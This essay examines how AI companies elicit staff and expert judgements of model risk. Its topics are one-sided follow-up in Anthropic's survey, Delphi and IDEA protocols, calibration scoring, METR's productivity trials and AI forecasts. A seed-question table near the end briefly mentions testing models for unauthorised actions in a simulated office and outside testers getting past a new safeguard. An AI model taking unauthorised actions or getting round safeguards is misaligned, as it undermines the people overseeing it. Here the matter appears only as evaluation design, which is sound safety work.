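How much to trust a revised answer depends on why the engineer changed it. If she thought the question was about short tasks rather than a junior researcher's whole job, she answered the wrong question, and the company should replace her first answer. If she understood the question but lowered her estimate after hearing from the organisers, the change is harder to interpret. She may have thought more carefully the second time, or sensed that her first answer was unwelcome. In its explanation, Anthropic does not say how many people were in each group.

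METR was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five people, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-ups, which are unlikely to reveal subtle pressure. An employee can feel such pressure even if nobody argues with her. If she knows that only high answers prompt a follow-up message, she can guess which answers the organisers doubt.

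METR also proposed a more accurate summary of the result, which was that one participant did not directly answer the question and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic could have been clearer still by separating the eleven people who initially chose the lowest option from the four who moved to it after a conversation.

Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would have lowered the Mythos Preview numbers too, which is a reasonable guess. But for Opus 4.6 it had followed up only with people who gave high answers, so it had not seen how the others would respond if asked what they meant.

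### Checking only the high answers

A simple example shows how one-sided follow-up affects a result. Suppose a company asks 20 staff whether a model meets a threshold. Five think it does and 15 think it doesn't, but 20% of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer.

Of the five who think the model meets the threshold, four say so and one says "not met". Of the other 15, twelve say "not met" and three say "met" by mistake. The company therefore receives seven "met" answers. If a follow-up conversation always reveals a person's real opinion, the results are:

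| Who the company contacts again | Final number of "met" answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 2 too many |
| Only the seven who said "met" | 4 | 1 too few |
| All 20 | 5 | None |

In this case, one-sided checking gives a more accurate result than no checking. But it cannot catch mistaken "not met" answers, so any remaining error makes the risk look lower than staff believe it is.

It also works less well when more staff think the model meets the threshold. With N staff, of whom T think it does, and a share e who slip, the average results are:

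no follow-up: T + e × (N − 2T)

one-sided follow-up: T − e × T

One-sided checking gives a more accurate total on average only if T is less than a third of N. If ten of the 20 staff think the model meets the threshold, the slips in the two directions cancel out, and the first answers give the correct total of ten. Checking only the "met" answers would reduce the total to eight. The method therefore does most harm when opinion is evenly split, which is also when the company most needs an accurate count.

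The example assumes that the conversations correct mistakes without changing anyone's mind. If one of the four people who really think the model meets the threshold gives way, the final number is three instead of five.

The same calculation isn't possible for the Opus 4.6 survey, because Anthropic did not publish evidence of mistakes in the other direction. Some of the eleven people it did not follow up with could have chosen "unlikely" because they imagined too high a threshold, such as replacing an experienced colleague.

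The simplest remedy is to contact everyone. With 20 staff, this takes only 13 more conversations than checking the seven high answers. The interviewer can ask each person what they took "drop-in replacement" to mean before looking at their answer, so that the answer doesn't influence the questioning. Checking a random few of the low answers would be a poor substitute in such a small group. If the interviewer picked four of the 13 people who said "not met", the chance of finding the one who had made a mistake would be only 31%.

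### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then show them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, revising their answers if they wish. The process usually lasts two or more rounds.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. In an experiment reported in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment showed that the method can bring experts' estimates closer together, but not that the final range was right.

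*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT-led study of 272 experts, used the method for 24 risks from AI in general. The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. Before each revision, they saw charts of the others' answers, along with anonymous comments and summaries of them. Including the comments themselves helps because a summary can emphasise one side. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

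For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to show how likely they thought each level was. Two invented experts show what this format adds:

| Expert | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, each expert's average is 3, yet one sees no chance of a catastrophe and the other sees a 30% chance. The real results include a less extreme example. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49, but experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years and the second a 16.6% chance. The 95% intervals overlap, however.

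The experts gave these estimates for a world in which companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. They then repeated the exercise for a world with practical, cost-effective measures:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
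| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with these measures, experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. They assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Experts still disagreed after three rounds. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of their lists. They also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts gave the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it. Median ratings of "extremely vulnerable" met this standard 81% of the time, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable".

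*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists several limitations that affect its probabilities. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and some volunteered through a public form, so they may have been unusually worried. They rated only risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Forecasting tournaments have given far lower probabilities for AI catastrophes by 2030 (0.01% to 0.35%), but one of them counted only events with at least 800 million deaths, whereas a million was enough in this study. The severity scale also had a gap, because a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

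In later rounds, each expert's questionnaire already contained their earlier answers. This saved time and may have helped experts resist the majority, because changing an answer took more effort than leaving it. For the same reason, a tired expert could leave a mistake in place. A company that wants staff to reconsider could instead show them their old answers only after they have given new ones.

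### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi that includes a discussion. Experts study the question and make private estimates, discuss the results as a group, then make a second set of private estimates. The organisers combine only the second set.

Murray and colleagues use IDEA to estimate how AI could change the risk of cyberattacks. They might ask how likely a criminal group is to succeed at developing a type of malware if it has a model that can solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

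For every question, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) recommends asking for the limits before the best guess, so that experts consider extreme possibilities before settling on a number.

The confidence figure allows organisers to compare ranges of different quality. Suppose an engineer gives limits of 2% and 20% and a best guess of 5%, and is 60% confident in that range. A simple rule stretches each side in proportion to reach 90% confidence:

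new lower limit = 5 − (5 − 2) × 90/60 = 0.5%

new upper limit = 5 + (20 − 5) × 90/60 = 27.5%

A colleague who gave the same limits with 90% confidence would keep the range of 2% to 20%. The rule is approximate and assumes that people know how confident they should be.

Murray and colleagues add short practice exercises and other help for experts who are not used to probabilities. They also invite experienced forecasters to join the discussion and question the experts' reasons. Experts make their two rounds of estimates in their own time, because one risk model can contain dozens of quantities. Even so, completing a model can take a month of part-time work, which would be too slow for most release decisions. A company could still use the protocol for one or two important questions, with a day for each step.

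The team lets the experts disagree. When it simulates the total risk, it picks one expert at random, uses all of that expert's estimates together, and repeats this many times. This avoids combinations of estimates that no expert believes. For example, one expert might expect many attacks that mostly fail, while another expects few attacks that mostly succeed. Neither would expect the first expert's number of attacks combined with the second's success rate.

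### Accuracy or only agreement

When people revise their answers after a discussion, the answers usually move closer together, but they don't necessarily become more accurate. For example, if five engineers estimate the chance that a model will cause a serious incident, and the true chance is 10%, their revised estimates could converge on 10% or on a wrong figure.

| | Estimates | Range | Average |
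|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 10%, 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% | 50 points | 30% |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 20%, 20%, 30%, 35%, 45% | 25 points | 30% |
| The two at 10% convince the others to move halfway towards them | 10%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 35% | 25 points | 20% |

Disagreement halves in both cases, but the group's average improves only when the people who know more persuade the others. If the two most persuasive engineers were wrong, the same process would make the average worse. A company that sees only the narrower range can't tell whether the average improved or got worse.

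Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed earlier experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who never exchanged views. They were less accurate in two studies and about equal in another two. In five of eight studies, they also did better than groups that held ordinary, unstructured discussions. Many of these studies involved students answering general knowledge questions.

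Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times in a row. When students saw other people's estimates between rounds, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the collective estimate did not become clearly more accurate.

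In that experiment people exchanged numbers without reasons. *Aggregated Knowledge From a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas and colleagues, 2018) describes an event in Buenos Aires where 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreement in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Hearing the reasoning behind a number may help people judge whether it is sensible, whereas the number alone mainly shows them what is popular. An organiser should therefore collect and share reasons as well as estimates.

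None of these questions is like estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, where there may be no one in the group who knows enough to lead the others to the right answer. Discussing that risk doesn't always produce agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics exchanged arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Colleagues at an AI company have often heard one another's arguments already, so discussion among them may add less information than discussion that includes outsiders.

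An organiser can test whether experts defer to the numbers they see. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person, who was reviewing a research team's work rather than disagreeing with his employer.

### Anonymity and outside interviewers

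Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s how strongly a group can influence people even when the answer is obvious. He asked students which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time. They went along much less often if one other person gave the right answer, or if they could write their own answers privately. A company that holds a discussion should therefore collect the revised estimates in writing rather than aloud. It should also avoid asking the most senior person to speak first.

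Anonymity protects respondents more than just keeping their answers from colleagues. In a confidential survey, the organisers know who gave each answer but promise not to reveal it, while in an anonymous survey they don't know. Anthony Ong and David Weiss compared the two in *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions* (2000), using students they knew had cheated. Of those who answered anonymously, 74% admitted it, compared with 25% of those promised only confidentiality. An engineer who thinks her company's model is dangerous has done nothing wrong, but she may also worry about who will learn of her answer. Anthropic's survey was not anonymous to whoever contacted the five respondents.

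Anonymity has drawbacks, however. Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (2012) that anonymous respondents admitted more embarrassing things but took less care and answered factual questions less accurately. An organiser also can't ask an anonymous respondent to clarify an answer. And with only sixteen respondents, a comment about a particular project may reveal who wrote it anyway.

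An outside interviewer could reduce this conflict. The interviewer would give each employee a code number, keep the list of names, and hold the same follow-up conversation with everyone. The company would receive the first answers, the revised answers and the reasons for any change, but no names. Only the interviewer, who has no influence over promotions, would need to know who had said what. The interviewer could also remove identifying details from an employee's answers and check the new wording with the employee before passing it on.

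No published study appears to have tested such an arrangement at an AI company. Staff would need to believe that the list of names was safe, and the interviewer would need to understand their work well enough to notice a misunderstanding. If the company chose and paid the interviewer, staff and readers might doubt whether the questioning was independent. METR had to rely on Anthropic's summaries of the follow-ups, but a reviewer who held the conversations could report directly whether staff had changed their minds or only corrected a misreading.

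## Checking judgements against known outcomes

An interviewer can find out what an engineer meant by her answer, but to check whether she was right, a company has to ask her about things whose outcome it knows or will soon know. The company has no such outcomes for catastrophes, so every check uses questions about something else. These checks help only if people who answer those questions well also judge risk well.

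### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A person can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. Suppose Ana and Ben give probabilities for the same fifty events, ten of which happen. Ana says 20% every time. Ben says 80% for ten of the events, of which eight happen, and 5% for the other forty, of which two happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's answers would help a company decide which events to prepare for. Psychologists use the term "discrimination" for the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

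The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.16, Ben scores 0.07, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

People differ widely in discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues of "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records. Superforecasters could make this distinction 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

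The Brier score is of little use for judging forecasts of very rare events. If Ana gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year, Ben gives it one in a million, and nothing happens, Ana scores 0.0001 and Ben practically 0, where lower is better. Even if Ana's 1% were correct, Ben would beat her by the same tiny margin in most years.

### Cooke's classical model

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a way to score experts and weight their answers. Risk analysts call it the classical model and have used it for nuclear accidents, volcanoes and many other hazards. Each expert answers the questions the organisers care about, plus a set of seed questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will.

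For every quantity, the expert gives three numbers. If asked how many of 200 tasks a new model will solve, she might say 80, 110 and 150, meaning that she sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 80, a 50% chance that it is below 110, and a 95% chance that it is below 150. These are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. They divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if she is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall into them over many questions.

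The calibration score measures how far her results are from those shares. Let p be the expected shares, s the shares she actually got, and N the number of seeds:

relative entropy = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

test statistic = 2N × relative entropy

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The relative entropy is zero if the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. For a well-calibrated expert with many seeds, the test statistic follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least as large as the one observed.

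Suppose Ana answers ten seed questions, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true values fall into her four intervals. Her shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so:

relative entropy = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.75

test statistic = 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15

Ana's ranges were far too narrow. She was 90% sure of each one, so she should have expected one of the ten true values to fall outside them, but six did. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about 0.2% of the time, so her calibration score is 0.002. The highest possible score with ten seeds is about 0.83, for a split of 1, 4, 4 and 1.

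Anyone could avoid Ana's problem by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The analyst first sets a range of possible answers for each question, wide enough to hold every expert's quantiles and the true value with a margin to spare. The score then compares the probability the expert put in each interval with the share r of the range that the interval covers:

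information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

On a test scored from 0 to 100, quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 give an information score of 1.15. Quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 give only 0.04, because they barely narrow the range of likely test results. The analyst averages the information scores over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined group the best score on the seeds. In this invented example it is 0.05:

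| Engineer | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0% |
| Ben | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Cara | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 16% |

Calibration mostly determines the weights because calibration scores can vary by a factor of hundreds, while information scores are usually much closer together. Ana would have had less than 1% of the weight even without the cut-off.

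If Ana then puts the chance of a serious incident at 20%, Ben at 2% and Cara at 5%, the weighted average is 2.5% and the plain average is 9%. Ana's seed answers are a good reason to distrust her confidence, but she may also have seen a danger that the others missed, and the weighted average would not reflect it at all.

### Does performance weighting work?

If analysts choose weights using a set of seed questions, the weights will look good on those questions. Cross-validation is a fairer test because the analyst calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and tests them on the rest.

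Abigail Colson and Cooke cross-validated performance weighting on 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and scored the results by multiplying calibration by information. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good.

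On new questions, the performance-weighted groups had about 75% of the equally weighted groups' calibration score but were about twice as informative. The overall score multiplies calibration by informativeness, so the performance-weighted groups scored about 1.5 times as high. A company that mainly fears false confidence about a dangerous model might not want to give up calibration for narrower ranges.

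The decision analyst Robert Clemen had raised doubts earlier, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weighting did better in nine, which is about what chance could produce. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who did badly on it, and the method is then tested on that same question.

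Another problem, which matters more for small surveys, is that well-calibrated people don't all get high calibration scores, because the score is a p-value. With ten seeds, equally good experts could score anywhere from near 0 to 0.83 by luck, and the model would give them very different weights. The scores are better for identifying people like Ana than for choosing between people like Ben and Cara.

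Murray and colleagues' cyber-risk simulation picks experts at random, so it weights them equally. The team could apply Cooke's weights by picking some experts more often, but it would need suitable seed questions, which are questions with known answers.

### METR's trial with software developers

The best-known check on developers' judgement of AI is about productivity, not risk. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the trial on which METR based its doubts about the Anthropic survey.

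METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't choose easier ones for the AI group. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

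| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

The developers predicted that the tasks would take less time, but they took longer, and the developers' estimate barely changed after they finished. The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer. Even if the true increase was only 2%, their later estimate of a 20% reduction was 22 percentage points too favourable.

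Outsiders did worse when Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The two groups expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39% and 38% respectively. The experts were paid $50, or $100 in some cases, minus an amount that grew with the square of their error, with a minimum of zero. That minimum gave some of them a reason to misreport. For example, an expert might think AI is equally likely to make no difference or to make developers four times as fast. Her honest average is 2.5 times as fast, which is so far from both possibilities that it would earn nothing either way. By answering "no difference", she would have an even chance of the full payment. Scoring rules such as the Brier score are called proper because people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that their payment rule was not proper,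 but used it because it was simple.

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI changed those times. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be perfect. Testing them only on task length would have made them look like good judges, so a seed question has to resemble the question the company cares about.

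Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects were large and had strict standards. People working on new or unfamiliar code might have gained time. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust message than "AI slows down developers".

### What has changed since early 2025

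METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, at $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

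The estimates moved towards a speed-up, though both later intervals include zero. METR calls the data very weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. These are the cases where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates.

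The misjudgement may have changed as well. The original developers had believed in a 20% saving, which would have been close to the 18% measured in late 2025. But their beliefs may have risen as the models improved, and METR's February results don't include the developers' average belief, so they can't show whether the gap between belief and measurement has closed.

METR has also tried to measure time savings from records of how people use AI. An exploratory analysis by METR (2026) covered seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It estimated that tasks done with the help of Claude Code would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The author treats these estimates as a loose upper limit on the real gain.

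Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and its own staff. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more worthwhile work a person produces with AI). The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Redwood Research made the same distinction about Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, which METR says came from a 130-person Slack poll.

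Survey respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. In the trial, which was under way that month, AI was slowing developers down. Both results could be right, because the two groups did different work and value is not the same as speed. But METR has some reason to think the survey answers are too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

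METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the trial may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect, or their work may suit AI less. METR weakly favours the first explanation. If that is right, telling engineers how far off earlier estimates were could be an easy way to improve their answers. However, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the differences between groups are no more than suggestive.

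METR advises AI companies to define carefully the quantity they are asking about, and to ask managers or productivity researchers rather than asking each employee about their own work. Managers may know more than individual employees about how much a team produces but less about how a model misbehaves, so asking them would not necessarily improve judgements about risk.

### From productivity to risk

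The trial is most relevant to thresholds for automated research. To answer a question such as "Does this model double the speed of our research?", staff must estimate almost the same quantity that the developers misjudged. The trial is also relevant, though less directly, to staff judgements about whether a model could replace a junior colleague, because they rely on the same experience of working with it.

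If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, they should also tend to overestimate a model's capabilities. Their "no" to whether a model has reached a capability threshold would then be stronger evidence of safety than it appears. But the trial is not enough reason to rely on this. It compared average times on ordinary tasks, whereas a threshold concerns what a model can do at its best, perhaps with better tools than staff have tried. And no participant in the trial had a release date or a safety standard that depended on their answer.

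The connection is much weaker for biological weapons or sabotage. An engineer may misjudge her own working speed because waiting for an AI feels easier than typing, but that mistake has no obvious equivalent when she estimates the chance of an epidemic. The trial is still evidence that people can use a system for many hours and be wrong about its effects, though it doesn't provide a number for correcting anyone's estimate of risk.

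This result also complicates the advice to prefer comparisons over absolute judgements. The developers compared how fast they worked with and without AI, a subject they knew very well, and on average they got it wrong.

### Forecasts about AI that have come due

Specialists in AI risk have also made predictions that researchers could later check. Most of them work outside AI companies, but the questions they answered relate more closely to risk than METR's do.

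The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

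Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

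The median expert had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them, so by the experts' own reasoning the risk should have been about five times their baseline. But when the institute questioned 77 forecasters later in 2025, their median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The later group included different kinds of experts, so this doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. It does suggest that people who estimate "if AI can do X, the risk will be Y" may not put the risk at Y once AI can do X.

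The later survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe, produced an error in the opposite direction. The non-profit Active Site was running a trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some without their biological safeguards. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

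| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages come from only about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't show that language models made novices worse. But a success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people instead of four, and so large a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy.

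Experts underestimated AI on a written virology test and overestimated it in a real laboratory. Developers judging whether a model could replace a junior researcher could make either mistake, since they see both its test scores and its everyday work. A company that assumed "experts always underestimate AI" would therefore correct some answers in the wrong direction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts has continued to underestimate AI models' test scores. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the advance was smaller than it looked, because 33% meant five problems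 out of 15, and earlier models had between them already solved three of the 15.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly all of the growth expected over eight months had come in less than three weeks. The forecast may turn out to be too low or, less probably, about right.

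Accurate forecasters can disagree about catastrophes, so their accuracy is not enough reason for a company to trust their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate people gave a median risk of 0.18% for a major outbreak, compared with 0.3% for everyone. After learning the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, so most did not think the evidence reduced the risk.

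### Checks that need no outcome

When there is no known answer, organisers can still look for contradictions. The design of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows this check. The team asked nine experts about benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and also estimated a baseline, the risk with little or no use of AI.

With such answers, an organiser can run three checks. The first is whether an expert's estimate falls below the baseline. If criminals succeed in 10% of attempts without AI, an expert who estimates 8% with AI may have misread the question. The second is whether she gives identical answers for easy and hard tasks, perhaps because she stopped paying attention to the difference. The third is how far her estimates are from those of the rest of the panel.

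Each of these checks can flag a correct answer. AI users did slightly worse than the baseline in Active Site's trial and clearly worse in METR's first one, so anyone who predicted those results would have failed the baseline check. Identical answers may be right if the obstacle lies elsewhere. For example, a model that writes better malware doesn't help a gang that can't launder the money. In 2025, someone who thought AI was about to match the virologists would have disagreed sharply with the panel and been correct. A failed check is therefore a reason to ask the expert what she meant rather than delete her answer.

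Agreement with the panel is also a weaker standard when the panel is divided. Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The spread grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Experts therefore agreed least about the most capable models, the ones a company most needs to assess. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

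Answers can pass these checks and contain no circular triads but still be inaccurate, because many different sets of numbers are equally coherent. Suppose the baseline is 2%, and one expert gives 3%, 5% and 9% for increasingly hard tasks, while another gives 6%, 20% and 60%. Both sets stay above the baseline and rise with difficulty, but at most one can be right.

In its 2026 survey, METR asked about the value of work done with AI in several ways, including how many months it would have taken to match a month of that work without AI, and what fraction of the value a person would have produced without it. Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer one half to the second. METR gave respondents points for contradictions and other anomalies, and removed ten of the original 359 for having too many points. The remaining answers were broadly consistent, though answers to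 the months and fraction questions disagreed more than METR had expected. METR still suspected that the answers were too high, and said it had few ways to test whether people's perceptions matched reality.

### Seed questions for a staff survey

An AI company has one advantage over most organisations that need seeds. It constantly runs tests whose results nobody knows in advance, so it can ask staff to predict them. The following questions are suggestions, and no published experiment has tested them on developers:

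| Seed question | When the company learns the answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 50 tasks in next week's hacking evaluation will the model solve? | Days | Knowledge of its capabilities |
| Which of two versions will take more unauthorised actions in a simulated office? | Days | Comparative judgement of risk |
| What share of the model's code changes will reviewers accept unedited next month? | Weeks | Whether it can do a colleague's work |
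| How many hours will outside testers need to get past a new safeguard? | Weeks | Judgement of safeguards |
| What will a trial find about how much the model helps novices? | Months | Usefulness outside benchmarks |

Staff should give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the numerical questions, and the organiser should lock the answers before the test begins. People who run the evaluation, or have seen early results, shouldn't answer questions about it. Saturated tests make poor seed questions because everyone can predict a score near 100%. A simple extension of the past trend, entered as another respondent, is a useful baseline. If staff can't beat it on the seed questions, their knowledge of the model may be adding less than the company assumes.

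Ten seed questions are enough to detect severe overconfidence, but not mild overconfidence. A well-calibrated engineer has about a 1% chance of four or more of the ten true values falling outside her 90% ranges. That chance rises to 12% if her ranges miss 20% of the time, and to 83% if they miss half the time. The questions also have to be reasonably independent. If all ten are about coding benchmarks and the model is unexpectedly good at coding, a single mistake may make her miss most of them. A company could spread the questions over several fields and add results from each new model.

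It is not publicly clear whether any AI company already uses seed questions. METR's recommendations to companies on productivity surveys don't include them. METR hopes to survey the same workers again and compare the gains they predicted with the gains they later report. That would reveal people whose expectations were wrong, but a worker who overestimates AI's help today may also overestimate it next year, and her prediction would then match her later report.

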